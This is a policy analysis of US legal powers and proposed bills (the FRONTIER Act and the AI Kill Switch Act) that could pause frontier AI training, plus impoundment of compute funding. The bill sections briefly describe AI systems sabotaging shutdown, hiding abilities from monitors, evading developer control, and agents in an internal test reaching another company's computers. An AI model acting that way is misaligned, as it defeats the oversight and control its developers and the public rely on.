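The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress now defines that term to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The act's powers are temporary. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so any order today would depend on a later one.

Under the priorities power, an agency can attach a rating to a contract. The supplier must fill that contract before unrated ones, and a "DX" rating comes ahead of a "DO" rating. Suppose a cloud company has rented 100,000 chips to a developer for a training run, and an agency places a DX-rated order for 60,000 of them to defend government networks. The company must serve the agency first, which leaves 40,000 chips for the run. If the run slows in proportion, the remaining work takes two and a half times as long.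 The developer could not recover damages from the cloud company, because the act protects suppliers who comply with it.

This would delay the run without forbidding it, and the agency would need money to buy the chips and a genuine use for them. The government used priority ratings during the Covid-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators made sooner.

The allocations power is broader, and it comes closer than any other federal power to an order to stop training. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways of using the act against a training run. Commerce could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet its safety requirements, or it could order developers that don't meet them to put other work ahead of frontier models.

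The author considered such a use unlikely and more aggressive than any before it. No president has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, and its limits are unclear. A developer would probably argue that Congress wrote the act to increase production, whereas the order would prevent it. Critics made a similar argument when President Biden used the act to make developers report their training runs and safety tests. The institute's author thought that argument was weak against a demand for information. It would be stronger against a ban, which is much further from anything the act has been used for.

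Recent court decisions would also help the developer. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear wording from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic or political importance. An article in the national-security law publication Lawfare makes this point about using the act to force a company to supply a product it does not already make. A president could still issue the order and leave the developer to sue. Unless a judge quickly suspended the order, the developer would have to stop the run or risk penalties.

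### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict certain transactions after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. The Treasury uses it for sanctions, including a ban on some cloud services to Russia. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it sooner with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

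The act requires a foreign interest. The government could use it to stop a sanctioned foreign company from renting American chips. It would be much harder to use against an American developer training a model for itself on an American company's machines. An administration might cite a foreign shareholder, such as Japan's SoftBank at OpenAI, but a minority stake is a weak reason to treat the developer's whole computing operation as foreign property.

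Restricting the model instead of the chips raises another problem, because an exception called the Berman Amendment keeps the president from using the act to block the flow of "informational materials". Legion argued that this exception covers Fable and its answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also struck down tariffs that Trump had based on emergency powers. Another Lawfare article concludes that courts would probably reject the act as a basis for mandatory review of American AI models.

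### Federal contracts

An agency can put conditions on the AI services it buys, refuse to renew a contract, and exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a security risk in February 2026, after the two disagreed about using AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein called the legal justification dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting the exclusion in court in June.

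Anthropic lost government business because of the exclusion, but the Pentagon gained no control over the company's budget or chips. Anthropic had other customers and kept expanding its compute. Contract conditions would matter more to a developer that depended on the government for much of its revenue.

Government action against one company can also influence others. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI signed its own contract for AI services on classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The think tank argues that OpenAI took note of what had happened to its competitor.

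### Voluntary reviews and the accord

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to decide which models count as frontier models and to set up a voluntary review of their cyber abilities. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The administration had reportedly considered making reviews compulsory but dropped the idea. Trump postponed an earlier signing in May because he thought parts of the order might slow the United States in its competition with China.

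An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can tell them how to use the powers Congress has given them, but it cannot create new powers over private companies, so a developer can skip the review. The order also does not give the agencies a veto if they dislike what they find or have not finished after 30 days. The review comes after most of the training is over.

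A developer can still find a government request hard to refuse. In late June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI agreed, but said this process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress contends that OpenAI had seen what could happen to a developer that refused. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, and the company may also have shared the security concerns. But Commerce had just shown that it could cut off access to a model with a letter, so OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) also describes officials as relying increasingly on existing powers and informal contacts with developers.

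On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such promises can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Ignoring the accord might count against a developer in a later lawsuit.

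The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these published milestones gives the auditor or the government the right to stop a training run, though an auditor could find a problem that leads a board to stop one.

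Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report is due after 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The force has no statutory power over developers, but some of its members do through their own offices. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can take action against companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

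In November the Justice Department launched its own task force to pursue foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force makes these cases a new priority for prosecutors without giving them any new authority over training.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a little-used provision, could help developers pause together. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a legal defence against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that such an agreement could pause the growth of training runs or set a common pace for it. Developers that were each afraid to stop alone could then stop at the same time with less legal risk. The president could withhold approval, but could not use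 section 708 to force any developer to join.

### The Texas pause on grid approvals

State officials can affect compute by controlling connections to the electricity grid. In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's jurisdiction, so the state has unusual freedom to decide who connects and when.

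Data centres that already have power keep running during a pause on new connections. Suppose a developer is training a model at a one-gigawatt site and expects to open a second, half-gigawatt site in March 2027. If officials delay approval for the second site by six months, it opens in September at the earliest. The current run finishes on schedule, but for those six months the developer has a third less capacity than it planned for its next models.

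The effect is slow and imprecise. Grid officials approve a site's demand for power but cannot easily tell whether its chips will train a frontier model, serve customers or run ordinary business software. Lifting the pause does not restore the lost time, because the owner may still have to finish the electrical work and install the chips. A developer with enough warning can rent capacity in another state or, if it can get the equipment, generate electricity on site.

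## How would proposed emergency orders to stop training work?

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow the Commerce Secretary to issue emergency orders requiring a private developer to stop training a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors.

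The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing an emergency order to stop training. The order could continue without a vote in Congress, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times.

### What the Secretary has to find

An emergency order can suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary could also issue a narrower order, such as one that bars only certain employees from working on the model or lets training continue once the developer has installed a particular safeguard.

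The ground for an order is an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, beyond what is publicly available;
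- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" may add little to this. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and sets no limit on how far away the harm itself can be. Suppose testers find that a half-trained model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer plans to release it in eight months. The Secretary could argue that the risk is already present. The developer would reply that "imminent" must mean more than that, or Congress would have left it out. Which reading prevails matters a lot for training, because a model that nobody outside the company can use is less likely to cause harm within days.

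The bill also leaves unclear whether the Secretary could suspend a new model's training in its first weeks. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later changes such as reinforcement learning. Further training of an existing frontier model is therefore clearly covered, but a new model starts below that threshold. If 100,000 H100 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, a new run takes about 29 days to pass it. Until then, the developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet. The Secretary could reply that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training such a model, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover unfinished runs.

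The Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, whom the Secretary appoints, but would not need that person's agreement to issue an order. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, which would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Secretary could still decide not to issue an order after a referral.

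### From the first order to a renewal

The process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue after only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before the order is issued, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing.

The order takes effect when the Secretary formally delivers it to the developer. It also binds anyone who knows about it and takes part in the suspended work, which could include a cloud company that runs the training job. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

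The developer then has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of receiving the application. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer but must show the developer the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it.

A provisional order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the ruling, whichever comes first, unless a final order has replaced it. A final order requires a full written finding that gives the facts and main reasons, and it lasts 90 days. Before a final order lapses, the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on the facts at that point.

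| Step | Developer applies on day 10 and the ruling takes 30 days | Developer applies on day 1 and the ruling takes 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary serves the provisional order | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Secretary rules after the hearing | Day 40 | Day 15 |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 45 | Day 22 |
| Final order issued that day lapses | Day 135 | Day 112 |
| One full renewal lapses | Day 225 | Day 202 |

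The provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the developer's application or on day 45, whichever is earlier. In the first case, seven days after the ruling would be day 47, so the order lapses on day 45. If the developer applies on day 1, the order lapses by day 38, even if the Secretary takes the full 30 days to rule.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect. The bill does not specify the hour when the provisional order expires, so it would be safer for the Secretary to sign the final order a day early.

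Delay by the Secretary at this stage favours the developer. If the developer has applied on time and the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary can no longer issue a final one. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

The Secretary must also rescind an order early if the developer meets its conditions, or if the work would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. But the bill sets no consequence for a late answer, so the order would remain in force until its normal end date.

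A 45-day order would last about a quarter to half as long as Epoch's analysts assumed GPT-4.5's final training run took. An order that lasted 225 days would be longer than that run.

### Congress receives reports but has no vote

Within three days of each order or renewal, the Secretary must send a copy and the reasons to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the judiciary committee of each chamber. The Secretary must also tell them when an order ends and report twice a year on the use of the power. The committees can hold hearings and put pressure on the Secretary, but they cannot end an order. To end one, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

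The default rule favours the developer, because every order lapses unless the Secretary acts. But the Secretary also issues the orders. Four full renewals would extend the final order in the first case to day 495, more than 16 months after the developer had to stop.

To renew an order, the Secretary must make a new written finding and publish the renewal, with redactions where necessary. The developer can challenge the renewal in court. The bill doesn't require provisional orders to be published, so the public might never learn of a stop that lasted 45 days.

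### When a judge can step in

Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, so a developer that thinks the Secretary misread its test results has to wait. If the provisional order lapses without a final one, an ordinary legal challenge never becomes possible. Only a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution can go to court without a final order.

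Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court must set a schedule within ten days, but the bill gives no deadline for a decision, and the order remains in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. If the developer in the first case sued on day 45, it could have been barred from training for 55 days before the court had to set a schedule.

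A developer that ignored an order would face a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. That may not stop a large company. Anthropic, for example, has purchase commitments and leases that average almost $200 million a day for the year to September 2027. The criminal penalties are a stronger deterrent, since anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

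### Is the speed justified?

The main argument for letting one official act first is that some of the harm would be irreversible. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread, but a developer wrongly ordered to stop training keeps its weights and can resume later. The evidence may also be incomplete when the danger appears. If the Secretary had to win a court case first, the training run could finish before the judge ruled.

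Section 8 would also limit officials' ability to stretch their other powers, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An order under section 8 would come with a hearing and an expiration date, whereas the Commerce Department's June 2026 export order against Anthropic had no published end date. An official could try to avoid these limits by giving a different reason, such as foreigners' access to controlled technology, but the developer could then sue and argue that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

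A mistaken order, however, could be very expensive. For the developer in the earlier example, which owes $6 billion a month for compute, a 45-day stop to all training and research would cost between $1.8 billion and $4.8 billion in idle chips. An order against one model would cost less if researchers could use the chips for something else, but the developer could still fall behind a competitor. Section 8 offers no compensation if the Secretary is wrong.

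The Secretary would also review their own decision, with a hearing officer they had chosen. That is a weak safeguard against an official who wants to punish one developer or help another. Even the appearance of a conflict of interest could damage confidence in an order. In November 2026, House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The investigation had not established any such influence.

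The bill gives the Secretary sole power to stop a training run but doesn't require the Secretary to use it. It says the Secretary "may" issue an order, even after an auditor has reported an imminent risk. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump, who can dismiss the Secretary, has resisted anything that could slow the AI industry. The under secretary's new office would also have little money of its own to investigate risks, because the bill provides no dedicated funding apart from limited fees.

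The need for speed is a strong reason to let the Secretary alone stop training for the first few days, but a much weaker reason to let the Secretary alone renew the order. By the time of a renewal, the Secretary has known the end date for 90 days, which is enough time to present the evidence to someone else. A judge could also start reviewing the evidence during the first 45 days while the order stays in force.

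### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a second bill on the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9917, 2026) would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown.

Press coverage, such as *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), connected the bill to the attack on Hugging Face. But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The sponsors had already written much of the bill by then, though the incident may have helped them get attention.

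The Homeland Security Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, and must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions or abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage also counts. Some of these incidents require no injury, so the threshold is in one respect lower than under the FRONTIER Act. But the Homeland Security Secretary can act only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on a forecast.

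| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Ground | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Training | Covered as "development" | Not mentioned |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None stated |
| If the Secretary does nothing further | The order lapses | The order continues |
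| Ordinary court review | Only after a final order | Available as soon as there is an order |
| Maximum civil fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

A company has 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider an order, but it must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. It can therefore get to a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill sets no end date for the order if the company loses. The Secretary has to report each order to Congress, which again has no vote.

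The bill's list of possible actions includes stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting a system down, but not stopping a training run. The list only gives actions an order "may include", so the Secretary could try to add training. An order to stop inference could also halt reinforcement learning in practice, as OpenAI's Control Room does, but not a run that trains a model only on existing text. The bill applies to systems that a company has already developed using more than $100 million worth of computing, so a new model early in its first run would probably not be covered.

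It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and the attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The government could argue that the test legally ended when the agents reached another company's computers. The model's unreleased status is a smaller obstacle, because OpenAI sells access to other models that meet the bill's cost and revenue thresholds. The bill would not cover a company that had never sold access to a model, however large its training runs.

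If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would block other federal orders based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorizing them expressly referred to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. Adding one sentence to either bill would prevent the conflict.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. House leaders had referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam asked for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted new rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

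The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast did not mention a hearing, committee vote or Senate counterpart for either bill, though that does not rule any of these out.

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act concerns state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would keep any state law stricter than the federal one. Ten days later, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

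Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the changes Politico described would affect the Secretary's power to issue or renew emergency orders.

Another House bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before its release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would not stop the training that comes before the review.

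Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed by then, it expires and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to promote it after that date, because he joins the House Democratic leadership in January and his party takes control of both chambers.

Democrats will need Republican votes even for a bill Trump is willing to sign. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is some room for agreement between the parties, but the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain.

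## Can a president withhold money that Congress approved for AI compute?

A president can pause spending while asking Congress to cancel it, but must release the money if Congress does not agree. In 2025 and 2026, President Trump avoided that rule by making some of his requests so late that the money expired before he had to release it. The rule applies only to appropriations, meaning money that Congress has approved by law for a stated purpose, so it does not cover private developers' budgets.

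### How much public money is involved

Several federal programmes pay for AI compute or affect its supply. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives university researchers access to chips, models and data. The Energy Department buys supercomputers for its national laboratories. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute, tests models for dangerous abilities. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises American chip factories.

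Congress began fiscal year 2027 without a finished budget. A stopgap law funds agencies until 11 December 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), so the amounts below come from earlier years. The last column compares them with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about $109 million a day.

| Programme | Public money | Time Anthropic took to spend as much |
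|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 | About 2 hours |
| Operations centre for the National AI Research Resource | Up to $35 million over five years, planned in 2025 | About 8 hours |
| Frontier or El Capitan, two of the Energy Department's largest supercomputers | About $600 million each | 5 to 6 days |
| CHIPS Act subsidies for factories | $39 billion over several years | About a year |

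In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource. That entire amount would be less than Anthropic spends in a month. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official quoted in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful computing. She wants researchers to have access to systems just below that level, close enough that ideas tested there can later move to larger ones.

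If a president withheld all the money in the first three rows, training at OpenAI or Anthropic would hardly slow. The cuts would do more to weaken outside scrutiny of these companies, because the standards institute could test fewer models and academics would have less compute to check developers' claims. The factory subsidies affect the supply of chips, but only years later.

### The president's request and the 45 days

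Most appropriations have an end date, often 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year. Before then, the agency must obligate the money, which means signing the grants or contracts that commit it. After that date, the agency cannot use any unobligated money for new grants or contracts.

An executive's refusal or delay in spending appropriated money is called impoundment. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after funding disputes with President Nixon. As GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) explains, the act allows only two kinds of impoundment. A rescission cancels money permanently, and a deferral delays spending for a time. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

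To seek a rescission, the president sends Congress a special message that gives the amount and the reasons. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, can then withhold the money while Congress considers the request. Congress can pass a bill that cancels all or part of the money. The act limits debate on such a bill, so the Senate can pass it with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

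If Congress does not complete a rescission bill within 45 days, the president must release the money and cannot propose rescinding it again. Congress can therefore refuse the request by not acting on it.

The 45 days are "calendar days of continuous session". Weekends count, but days when either chamber is on a break of more than three days do not. A four-week recess can therefore add four weeks to the withholding. Both chambers often avoid such breaks by meeting for a few minutes every third day, which keeps the count running while most members are at home. If a two-year Congress ends during the 45 days, the count starts again in the next one.

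The president cannot withhold money, even with a special message, if a law requires an agency to pay a particular sum. GAO applied this rule to grants that the Institute of Museum and Library Services must pay to state libraries. Congress could protect a compute programme the same way by writing that the agency "shall" pay a fixed amount to each eligible university.

### One request in March and one in August

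Suppose Congress gives the NSF $200 million to rent chips for university researchers, the money expires on 30 September 2027, and the president asks Congress to cancel all of it. The table compares a request sent on 1 March with one sent on 27 August. In the rows with a recess, Congress holds no sessions, even short ones, for 14 days from 27 March in the March case, or for the ten days after the request in the August case.

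| | Sent on 1 March | Sent on 27 August |
|---|---|---|
| 45th day without a long recess | 15 April | 11 October |
| 45th day with the recess | 29 April | 21 October |
| Days left to spend the money after that, with the recess | 154 | None |

If Congress does nothing about the March request, the NSF gets its $200 million back at the end of April and has five months to sign contracts. In that case, the president will have delayed the programme by about two months.

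If the president sends the request on 27 August, the money expires before the 45 days are over. If he withholds the money until it expires, the researchers never get their chips, even though Congress has not voted to cancel anything. This is called a pocket rescission.

Without a long recess, a president would have to send the request by 16 August for the 45 days to end by 30 September. If the president sent it on 16 August, the NSF would get the money back on the day it expires, too late to compare applications and sign contracts. A recess makes this worse for the researchers because it pauses the 45-day count without moving the expiry date.

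Pocket rescissions do not work on money without an expiry date. The CHIPS Act's factory subsidies remain available until the government spends them, so a president who asked Congress to cancel them in late August would still have to release them that autumn if Congress did not agree.

### Are pocket rescissions legal?

In August 2025 Trump used a pocket rescission to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first such move in nearly 50 years, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, an Associated Press report. On 25 September 2026 he used another to block $810 million from 11 accounts, mostly for domestic programmes. Five days of the fiscal year remained, and the House was away until after the November election.

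The White House argues that pocket rescissions are legal because the 1974 act does not expressly prohibit them, according to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). The act also sets no deadline for requesting a rescission. Congress required deferrals to end while the agency can still spend the money, so a lawyer for the administration could argue that Congress would have set a similar limit on rescissions if it had wanted one.

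GAO rejected the White House's reading of the law in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, its review of the September 2026 request. The act lets the president withhold money only temporarily and requires him to make it available unless Congress completes a bill to rescind it. If he could hold the money until it expired, he could cancel an appropriation alone, although the Constitution gives Congress control over spending. GAO reached the same conclusion in 2018, during Trump's first term, which weakens OMB director Russell Vought's claim that GAO's legal opinions depend on whether a Democrat is president.

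GAO's reading fits the rest of the act better. Under the White House's reading, if Congress did not vote, the NSF's $200 million would be released after a March request but canceled after a late August one. Nothing in the procedure suggests that Congress wanted the date to make that difference. The administration's best point is that the act never directly addresses money that expires during the 45 days.

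On 30 September 2026, two Democratic senators, Patty Murray and Jeff Merkley, tried to pass a bill that would have cancelled the latest pocket rescission and banned rescission requests made within 90 days of the money's expiry. In the NSF example, the ban would have started on 2 July. Ron Johnson, the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee, blocked the bill, as Steptoe reported.

### Delaying or redirecting the money

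A president can defer spending for only three reasons: to prepare for contingencies, to make savings that changed requirements or greater efficiency allow, or because another law specifically permits it. Disagreeing with the programme is not one of them. The NSF could perhaps wait three months for a cheaper generation of chips, but the president could not withhold the money on the grounds that universities should leave AI research to companies.

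The president must also send Congress a special message to defer spending, but Congress doesn't have to approve the deferral. The original act let either chamber end a deferral with a resolution. In the 1980s the courts found this kind of congressional veto unconstitutional, and Congress then narrowed the permitted reasons for a deferral to the current three. Congress can still force the president to spend the money by passing a new law, but he could veto it.

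Agencies can also spend money late for ordinary reasons. GAO calls this a programmatic delay and does not treat it as impoundment if the agency is taking reasonable steps to spend the money. In 2017, for example, the Energy Department held up awards from its advanced research agency for several months while new officials reviewed them. It then approved nearly all of them, and GAO found no violation.

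Outsiders would need a compute programme's contracts and delivery dates to tell whether a delay was deliberate or caused by a supplier. OMB can also slow spending through apportionment, its routine process for releasing an agency's money in portions. According to the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy, *Science* reported in March 2026 that OMB was using this process to slow money for the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

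Redirecting money is often easier than withholding it. Congress frequently gives an agency a lump sum and explains in a committee report how it expects the agency to divide the money. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a decision of October 2026, confirms that such a report does not bind the agency unless the appropriation refers to the report. The agency may choose among the purposes the lump sum covers, but must spend the whole amount on one or more of them.

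If the $200 million in the example appeared only in a committee report, the NSF could lawfully spend it on oceanography, but it could not simply leave the money unspent.

The Education Department used this kind of freedom in 2025. Congress had allocated $90 million for training teachers, and the department moved all of it to a grant programme for American history and civics. Lieberman (2026) reports in *Trump Sidestepped Congress on More Than $1 Billion in Ed. Spending* that the department shifted more than $700 million between programmes in total. Budget experts told Lieberman that they could not remember an administration doing this in recent decades. Congress may have made it easier by passing an abbreviated budget that year, which did not set a separate amount for every programme.

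Congress can restrict such shifts by writing limits into the appropriation. In October 2026 a federal court in California suspended a reorganisation of the Agriculture Department because two spending laws prohibited moving money in this way, according to National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026). Both laws allowed an exception if the appropriations committees agreed. Neither side defended that exception, and the court held it unconstitutional because a committee cannot change a law by itself.

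### What GAO found in 2025 and 2026

GAO reviews the president's special messages and must report to Congress any impoundment he has not disclosed in one. By December 2026, GAO had found 12 violations by the Trump administration, according to a Federal News Network count cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (2026).

One of the largest cases involved NIH, which funds medical research. Between February and June 2025 it terminated more than 1,800 grants, many of them following Trump's orders to end spending on diversity programmes. The health department had also stopped NIH from announcing the meetings at which experts review applications. The law requires NIH to announce these meetings in advance, so it could approve few new grants for several weeks.

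GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (August 2025) found that from February to June, NIH committed almost $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024, or 62% of the earlier amount. The president had sent Congress no special message, and GAO concluded that NIH had broken the law. The health department replied that NIH had caught up on reviewing applications, but gave GAO no current spending figures.

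GAO had to rely on public data partly because OMB had removed its apportionment records from the internet. Those records show how much money OMB has released to each agency and when. Without them, GAO could see that NIH was spending less, but had a harder time tracing the decision to OMB.

In October 2026 GAO found that the health department had also illegally withheld money from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which studies patient safety and medical care. The department had dismissed the staff who ran the agency's grants, and the agency then awarded fewer grants. GAO did not accept this as a programmatic delay. The department withheld $78 million, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*. That week's findings on education and health research covered more than $1 billion in total, according to Politico, as quoted by fedbudgetguy.

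A similar cut could stop a compute programme without anyone formally cancelling it. If the NSF dismissed the few people who assign computing time and sign contracts with cloud companies, the money would go unspent until it expired.

The White House does not accept that GAO's findings bind it. In May 2025 GAO found that the Transportation Department was illegally blocking a $5 billion programme for electric vehicle chargers. Vought called such findings "non-events with no consequence", according to WBHM's *The White House rejects a watchdog finding that it's breaking the law*. He has also argued that the 1974 act is unconstitutional. A GAO finding does not release any money by itself, so somebody has to persuade a court to order the release.

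### Who can sue

The act lets the comptroller general, who heads GAO, sue for the release of withheld money. GAO must first send Congress a statement explaining the case and then wait 25 days of continuous session, counted the same way as the 45 days.

That wait makes GAO's power to sue almost useless against a pocket rescission. In the NSF example, even if GAO sent its statement on the day of the August request, it could not sue until 22 September, eight days before the money expired. If Congress took the ten-day recess, GAO would have to wait until 1 October. After Trump's request of 25 September 2026, GAO could not have sued in time.

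GAO has used its power to sue only once, in 1975, and dropped that case after the government released the money. It has not sued the Trump administration. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said this was because GAO has only an acting head, who "understandably is wary" of suing without Congress's direct approval.

Gene Dodaro retired as comptroller general at the end of 2025, and Orice Brown has led GAO since, according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*. In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, one of Vought's deputies at OMB, for the 15-year term. A Senate committee approved him 8–7 along party lines on 1 December.

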